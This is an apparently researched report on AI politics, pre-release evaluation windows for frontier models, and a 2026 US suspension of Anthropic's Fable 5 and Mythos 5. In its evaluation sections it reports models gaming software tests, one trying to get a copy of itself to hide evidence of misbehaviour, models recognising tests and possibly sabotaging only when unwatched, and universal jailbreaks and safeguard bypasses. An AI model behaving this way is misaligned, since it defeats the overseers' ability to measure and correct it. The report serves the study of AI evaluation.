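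AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the campaign, according to a tally quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

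Leading the Future could still cite a good record in the primaries, where 25 of the first 28 candidates it supported won, according to CNBC. But a super PAC can improve its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. This raised the win rate of the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite or likely winner but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

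By the autumn, the AI donors were losing confidence. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Dayen (2026) reported in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest backers were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates who received it. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

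The exception was a Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

These results don't show that AI decided many races. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them, but some of the Republicans whom AI groups supported would probably have lost anyway. Election results also can't show whether a legislator quietly dropped an AI bill for fear that what happened to Bores would happen to them. The visible evidence suggests that legislators weren't scared off. After the June primaries, *AI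 money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) described candidates who favoured AI safety rules as "far from silenced". In the autumn, Leading the Future itself spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Have AI companies mobilised their users?

There is little evidence that AI companies have turned their users against a bill, as Uber did in New York. No large chatbot developer is known to have put a petition in its app or asked users to call a legislator. OpenAI could reach far more people this way than Uber ever could, at almost no cost.

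The closest parallel is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In early 2026 it emailed people in Washington, DC, asking them to press city officials to let it launch there, WIRED reported. It also stepped up its lobbying. In April a council member, Charles Allen, introduced a bill that would allow robotaxis but charge their operators for each mile and require a backup power system, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). Wen and colleagues had found a similar mix of permission and stricter rules for ride-hailing. But a robotaxi service is much closer to Uber than to a chatbot, and unlike ChatGPT, it needs a city's permission to operate.

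OpenAI has also tried to appeal to voters by backing a proposed California ballot initiative on children's safety. EPIC, a privacy group, opposed it because the protections were too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. If passed, the initiative would have let the company help write the rules it had to follow, as Proposition 22 did for Uber. Unlike Uber, though, OpenAI was not asking users to save a product they were about to lose.

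AI companies may not have mobilised their users because they had no need to. No American legislature has come close to taking ChatGPT away from adults, and a company would find it hard to organise a protest against a reporting requirement. Companies may also doubt that their users would take their side. TikTok's calls to Congress backfired, and the people most devoted to GPT-4o were demanding that officials hold OpenAI to account.

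### Public opinion and new restrictions

Americans use AI a great deal but still want the government to regulate it. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Hashim and Irwin wrote in October 2026 that voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation, and they thought recent incidents of AI systems escaping control had strengthened the demand. General survey questions don't specify what people would have to give up, so support might fall if a rule removed a feature they used every day.

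Some officials have acted against AI products despite the possible political risk. In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). These are the country's two largest school districts. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Most state attorneys general are elected, and those who sued evidently did not think it would ruin their chances of winning.

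Other politicians want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a similar ban in October.

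Most of these measures leave adult users with the products they already have. The school bans apply to children, the ballot measures concerned buildings, and a ban on superintelligence is aimed mainly at systems that do not yet exist. The measures show that AI companies cannot easily block regulation in general, but they are weaker evidence on whether a government could withdraw a popular model. The Sanders bill might be a better test if it advanced, because it would also cover existing systems, as Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

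### Strategy and by-product

ChatGPT is not a good example of regulatory entrepreneurship. It raised disputes about copyright and privacy, but no licensing law like the taxi code blocked its launch. OpenAI gained most of its users because people found the product useful, and any political protection those users give the company is largely a by-product.

Leading the Future is a deliberate political strategy, but it relied on rich donors and television advertisements, so it looks more like the lobbying of an established industry than like Uber's campaign in New York. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, did cite the speed of adoption, telling CNBC that lawmakers needed to settle the rules urgently because the technology "is being adopted quickly, at scale". Supporters of stronger regulation make much the same argument.

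A company cannot fully control support that arises as a by-product. GPT-4o's users organised without OpenAI's help, made the company reverse a decision within a day, and later took their complaints to the authorities. A government that withdrew a model could face a similar reaction even if the developer cooperated. This would be more likely if the government acted suddenly and left users without a substitute they accepted, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

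A delay before release is less likely to provoke such a protest, because nobody has yet built a business or a friendship around the model. Customers may be impatient for it, and investors may worry that a competitor will launch first, but existing users can keep the models they already use while an institute finishes its tests.

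## How long do outside evaluators get before release?

Outside evaluators usually get about one working week with a new model before its release, judging by published figures. Since late 2024, the published windows have ranged from three working days to four weeks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum in most cases, about four times the usual window.

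Most of the figures concern private evaluators, not safety institutes. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, accounts for more than half of them. Another comes from SecureBio, which tests what models can do with dangerous biology. These groups depend on a developer's cooperation much as AISI and CAISI do, so their experience is a reasonable guide to what an institute can expect.

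### Documented windows

The figures for four models come directly from the evaluator or the developer. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before its release and had four weeks of access to GPT-5, according to its report on that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the time that AISI and CAISI each had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives the time METR had.

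The other figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen drafted it with Claude, spot-checked the results and tells readers to consult the originals. The post matches the original documents on GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so its other entries are probably sound, though a little less reliable than figures taken directly from the originals.

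The business-day column counts weekdays, including the first and last day of testing, and ignores public holidays. A week counts as five days.

| Release | Model | Evaluator | Reported time | Business days (share of 20) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (history) | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 (25%) | miclchen |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most work done in 1 week | 5 (25%) | miclchen |
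| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 1 week | 5 (25%) | METR |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 3 weeks | 15 (75%) | miclchen |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 weeks of testing | 20 (100%) of access, 15 (75%) of testing | METR, miclchen |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Access 7 days before release | At most 5 (25%) | miclchen |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | 10 (50%) | miclchen |
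| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | 6 (30%) | miclchen |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 (25%) | miclchen |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 (15%) | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 (25%) | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 (30%) | miclchen |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | METR, AISI | Not established | – | – |
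| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Not established | – | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | 10 (50%) | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan and others | Not established | – | – |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not established | Not established | – | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established | – | – |

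In seven of the 13 evaluations with a known length, the evaluator had five business days or fewer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 is the only one in the table that reaches the 20-day yardstick, and it does so only if the count starts when METR first got access, rather than covering just its active testing.

Some of these figures may count working days rather than calendar days. OpenAI's system card for o3 says METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR says three weeks. The two agree if OpenAI counted working days. AISI's eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 could also be working days, which would raise them from 30% to 40% of the yardstick.

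Since June 2026, the only established evaluation length is METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI had no time with that model before release because Anthropic withheld it.

Outsiders did test other large models released that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers four pieces of work by AISI, on cyberattacks, safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and let it read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes outside attempts to get past the model's safeguards, including work with the security firm Gray Swan. But this isn't enough to tell whether evaluators got more or less time in the second half of the year.

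### Access and working time

An evaluator with a week's access may spend much less than a week testing. CAISI's one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", according to the system card that miclchen quotes. If the red-teaming took close to that minimum, it lasted 10 to 15% as long as the yardstick.

Some of the time before release also has to go to reporting results and fixing problems. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before OpenAI released the model. With o1-preview, METR stopped testing three days before release. Testing right up to release would give evaluators more time but leave the developer no chance to change anything.

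AISI's study of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research lasted three working days. Anthropic doesn't say when AISI first received the model for that study, so the institute may have had access for longer. The three days are therefore weaker evidence about *W*, the time from first access to release, than about the length of the study.

How much an evaluator can do in a given time also depends on what the developer shares. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the company's research team. It also ran a few tests of its own during its ten days of access. METR probably learned more this way than it would have from ten days with the model alone, although it had to trust Anthropic's numbers.

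An evaluator also needs less time for a model that resembles one it already knows. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". For a minor update, the evaluator can reuse its tests and compare the results with the previous model's, as AISI did when it compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Five days could therefore be enough for an update but far too short for a model with new abilities, and nobody can be sure which kind a model is before testing it.

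### Changing checkpoints

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one released, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

In that case the tested and released versions seem to have differed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the released model refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the version AISI tested, and said somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, so it expected AISI's main finding to hold. For Opus 4.6, AISI itself later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to fit the final model. Even so, an evaluator with an early checkpoint has to set aside time to check its results again.

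A new checkpoint can also interrupt work in progress. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another two days later. The model came out on February 5, so Apollo had at most eight business days before release, and miclchen says its actual testing time was shorter. Many of the windows in the table would be shorter, possibly by a lot, if they were counted from the day the evaluator received the *final* model, but developers rarely publish that date.

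### Windows that nobody publishes

All 13 known testing periods are for OpenAI or Anthropic models. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", which is too vague to include. Outside groups also tested many other models for an unstated time, as miclchen acknowledges. It isn't clear which way these gaps bias the table, because developers that gave evaluators plenty of time have a reason to publicise it, but evaluators who felt rushed also have a reason to say so.

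Evaluators are not always free to publish what they know. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. There is no sign that they removed a date, but a company with that power could hide how little time it gave evaluators.

The table also leaves out models whose developers gave nobody early access. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 reports between September 2024 and November 2025. METR wrote three of them, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. It presumably had to wait for each model's release and so had no time to evaluate it beforehand. An average of the published figures would miss such cases and make early access look more common than it is.

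The release date can be uncertain too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a limited set of organisations and said the model would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Evaluators therefore had a few more days if their time is counted up to general release. The later date is more relevant to tests of what ordinary users might do with the model.

### Testing inside the developers

Developers can start testing long before any outsider has access. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, including versions without safeguards, and used all their scores in its capability assessment. OpenAI realised soon after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It released the model on September 3, so its staff had probably been assessing the risk for several weeks by then.

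Even so, developers run short of time. Anthropic ran its slowest biology studies of Opus 4.6 on an early checkpoint, as it had with Opus 4.5, because they took longer than its automated tests. In one, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours over three days designing new biological procedures, with or without the model's help, and several experts graded their reports. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results "under time pressure". It did not think this had distorted the results, but it warned that staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

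In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. The same people said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compared the days allowed for o3 with the six months allowed for GPT-4, and said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

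OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and therefore shorter. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's argument is fair for automated tests, since a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight. It is less convincing for studies with human participants, because people work no faster than they did in 2023.

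Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates how much testing time has shrunk. METR spent three weeks on o3, so not every tester had only days, and the six months for GPT-4 covered a whole testing programme, not one evaluator's access. But eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI conceded in its reply that testing had become shorter, disputing only whether it had become worse.

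### Are the windows getting shorter?

Outside evaluators probably had more time before late 2024. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. It gave outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, roughly ten weeks before launch. OpenAI did not say how long any one person or group had either model, so these figures can't be compared directly with METR's six days with o1-preview.

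From 2025 onwards, the published testing periods vary without a clear trend. The median was 5.5 business days in both 2025 (eight evaluations) and 2026 (four evaluations). With so few cases, a single new disclosure could change either median. The medians also combine long studies of a model's general abilities with short studies of a single risk.

METR's time with Anthropic's models has increased, while AISI's documented time has fallen overall. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025 and had two weeks with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Over much the same period, AISI's documented time went from at most five business days with Sonnet 4.5 to six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and then to none with Mythos 5.1. These figures don't establish a steady decline, because AISI also did extensive work on Mythos 5 in between, and the length of that work is not known.

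METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models are the longest series involving the same evaluator and developer. METR had about a week each with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, then spent three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5. It spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR could build on its conclusions about GPT-5 from three months earlier, so the shorter evaluation may not mean that OpenAI had become less willing to give it time.

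## What does a short evaluation window miss?

Evaluators can run fewer trials in a short window, but extra computers can often make up for that. It is harder to make up for the time people need to notice that a test has gone wrong, design a better one and decide what the results mean. An evaluator with five days can usually run its existing tests, but it can rarely build new ones for behaviour it did not expect.

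### Preparing the tests

Before testing starts, the evaluator needs a contract, accounts and a secure way to handle confidential information. It may also need a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. AI does little to speed up legal negotiations, but the two sides can settle most terms before the model is ready. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests following common standards and appointing a dedicated contact at the developer, which would save both sides time.

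The evaluator then decides what to measure and adapts its tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government institutes whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends planning, reviewing and approving the experiments before the model arrives. AI can also write much of the test code, so preparation need not use up much of the window.

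Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, can't begin until evaluators have the model. A model may fail a task because it misread the instructions or because it lacked a suitable scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. The evaluator changes the prompt or scaffold, runs the test again and checks the result. An AI can try hundreds of prompts overnight, but each round builds on the last, and a person still has to judge whether a failure comes from the model or the test.

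METR had this problem with o1-preview in 2024. Small changes to the scaffold improved the model's performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR said it tested o3 the following year in "a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Too little time for elicitation therefore tends to make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

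### Running tests and reading transcripts

Evaluators start with small runs to catch bugs, then move on to full ones. Extra computers help a great deal because many trials can run at once, but they can't do much to shorten a single trial. If a model works on a task for eight hours, evaluators wait eight hours for the result.

Evaluators also need harder tasks, which computers don't supply. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite represent 16 hours or more of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's results for the strongest models are therefore unstable, and a longer window would help only if METR used it to build harder tasks.

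After the runs, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the result can depend on this step. METR estimates how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Running the same tests more times would have produced more transcripts but would not have settled how to count the attempts that involved cheating.

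AI can read transcripts faster than people can and flag suspected cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking a sample of the AI's judgements against human ones. This matters most when time is short and evaluators are most tempted to trust the AI. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the agents that hacked Hugging Face. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

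### Safeguards and repairs

Testers can find flaws in safeguards quickly. In GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different forbidden requests. It also found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a widely used AI chip. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. But even a search this large cannot show that no jailbreaks remain, and AISI still expected further testing to find more like its own.

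Repairing a flaw often takes longer than finding it. The developer has to reproduce the attack and change the safeguards without blocking too many legitimate users, and then the tester has to test them again. Four private firms had more than a month to test GPT-5.6's safeguards, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. After AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A few more days might have been enough to fix the problem and repeat the test.

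Evaluators also need time to write up their results. AI can draft a report, but staff still have to agree on what the evidence supports, and the developer may want to check the text for confidential information. When time is short, evaluators often claim less. In their joint report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment" of what the model could do.

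### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 trials. Each trial takes eight hours, and the evaluator can run 100 at once. If p is the chance of the behaviour in one trial and n is the number of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

In 72 hours, the evaluator can run nine batches, or 900 trials, which leaves a 41% chance of never seeing the behaviour. In ten days it can run 3,000 trials, which reduces that chance to 5%.

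More computers can close this gap. An evaluator that runs 334 trials at once can complete about 3,000 in 72 hours, and one that runs 3,000 at once needs eight hours. Either way, reviewers then have about 24,000 hours of activity to examine. If those reviewers, human or AI, recognise the behaviour only half the time, the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 78%.

The formula also assumes that the test can trigger the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when it controls real money, and the test involves none, p is zero and running more trials won't reveal the behaviour. Once computing power is plentiful, test design and analysis become the main limits on evaluation.

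Some behaviour is too rare to find reliably in any realistic number of trials. Anthropic ran about 100,000 queries in its automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and said the audit was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". Even if every query were an independent trial, a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would have had less than a 10% chance of appearing. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent one message a week, the same behaviour would occur about 1,200 times a week.

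*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial solution. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict bad responses across up to 1,000 times as many queries. This helps evaluators anticipate failures they have not seen, as long as their test queries resemble those users will send.

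### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

After brief early access to Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment (severe cases of the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), but the model often said it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model.

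Anthropic published this statement and released the model anyway. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a "flashing alarm" had become a procedural footnote. The essay is right that an inconclusive test should not reassure anyone, but Anthropic also had its own tests and AISI's, so the release did not depend on Apollo's answer. A fuller outside review, METR's assessment of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk, is dated March 2026, more than three weeks after the release (METR, 2026).

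AISI had three working days and got further than Apollo. It found no sabotage of AI safety research, and the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier Claude models. AISI probably got further partly because it already had suitable scenarios. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a preview of Opus 4.5 expressed no disbelief at similar research scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because AISI and Apollo tested for different things, but it suggests that preparation before the evaluation window can matter more than a few extra days.

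However, a model can recognise a test without saying so. When AISI asked models to judge single interactions, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 15% or less for the earlier models. Suppose the model in the worked example recognised tests at that rate and behaved well whenever it did. The chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour in 3,000 trials would fall from 95% to about 80%. If it recognised every test, the chance would be zero. AISI acknowledged that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

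### Can better access replace time?

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate needs of an outside evaluator. They say that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. This conclusion rests on published reports and discussions with experts, since nobody has run an experiment that gave similar evaluators different amounts of time. The paper also assumes a fixed number of staff. A larger team could do some of the work in parallel, but it would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

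Better access can make up for some lost time. If developers let evaluators see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, evaluators can estimate how likely a short dangerous answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Information about the developer's own tests can also save evaluators from repeating them. But evaluators need time to read that information and use the extra access, so receiving hundreds of pages two days before launch doesn't help much.

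Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and even the lowest gives evaluators at least 20 business days. They acknowledge that a long window can delay a release, take up the developer's staff time and leave the evaluator with results from an outdated checkpoint.

### Flaws found after release

Public cases in which a longer window would clearly have caught a flaw that testers missed are hard to find. The best candidate comes from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, which for the first time let an automated investigator give the model a simulated computer with a screen, a word processor and a spreadsheet program. The model filled a spreadsheet with instructions for making mustard gas, although such misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5, which was already on the market, gave similar results in the same environment. More time before Opus 4.5's release would have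 helped only if someone had thought of the spreadsheet test.

Before OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests and small user trials looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it released the update. A longer window might have given staff time to develop a proper test based on the testers' concerns, but OpenAI could also have taken the warning more seriously in the time it had. Safeguards can also fail after launch, as a bypass reported in June 2026 showed.

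### Learning through deployment

The GPT-4o update also supports the best argument against long windows, that real use reveals problems no laboratory test will find. Millions of users noticed within days what OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI says it starts with conservative safeguards and improves them "based on what we learn from real-world use", an approach it calls iterative deployment. It adds that delay has a downside, because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders who get the model early can repair their systems before attackers have something stronger.

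This argument works well when a harm is visible, fairly small and easy to reverse. When users complained about flattery, for example, OpenAI restored the previous version. But someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack will not report it, and others may not find out for months. By then it is too late for the developer to prevent the harm, and a patch cannot undo it. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, since it reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological and hacking abilities for vetted users.

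Developers can also learn from real use without releasing the new model. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the final reply, and used an automated grader to find violations. One prediction was that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. But these conversations were with an older model, and people may ask a more capable one for things that nobody had thought to request before.

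Models that recognise tests strengthen the case for deployment, because a model in real use has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Anthropic's own analysis suggested that test awareness had improved Opus 4.6's behaviour only modestly, but this may not hold for later models. A model that misbehaves only when it expects to go unnoticed could also fool the systems that monitor it after release.

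METR discussed this possibility in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents. But it said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

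METR tried this kind of access in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues report in their paper on embedded assessments that the work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only send prompts to the model would have had little chance of finding them, even with a much longer window.

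## Can a government withdraw a model after release?

A government can force a developer to withdraw a model after release, at least if the model is new and runs only on the developer's servers. The United States did this in June 2026 with two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, so the episode is better evidence about suspending a model than about removing one permanently.

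### June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went on general release with strict limits on hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the American government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

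The National Security Agency was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls even before the launch, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had told the government that it was adding about 50 organisations to a list of recipients that officials had already approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

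Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day.

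At about 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic didn't do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

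Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's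 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Officials had reportedly warned the company that this launch would be the first test of the president's new executive order on AI.

The government may also have had a reason it did not give Anthropic. It suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor could not establish which group was involved or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

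Anthropic replied that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it no details to work with.

Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders ask every day.

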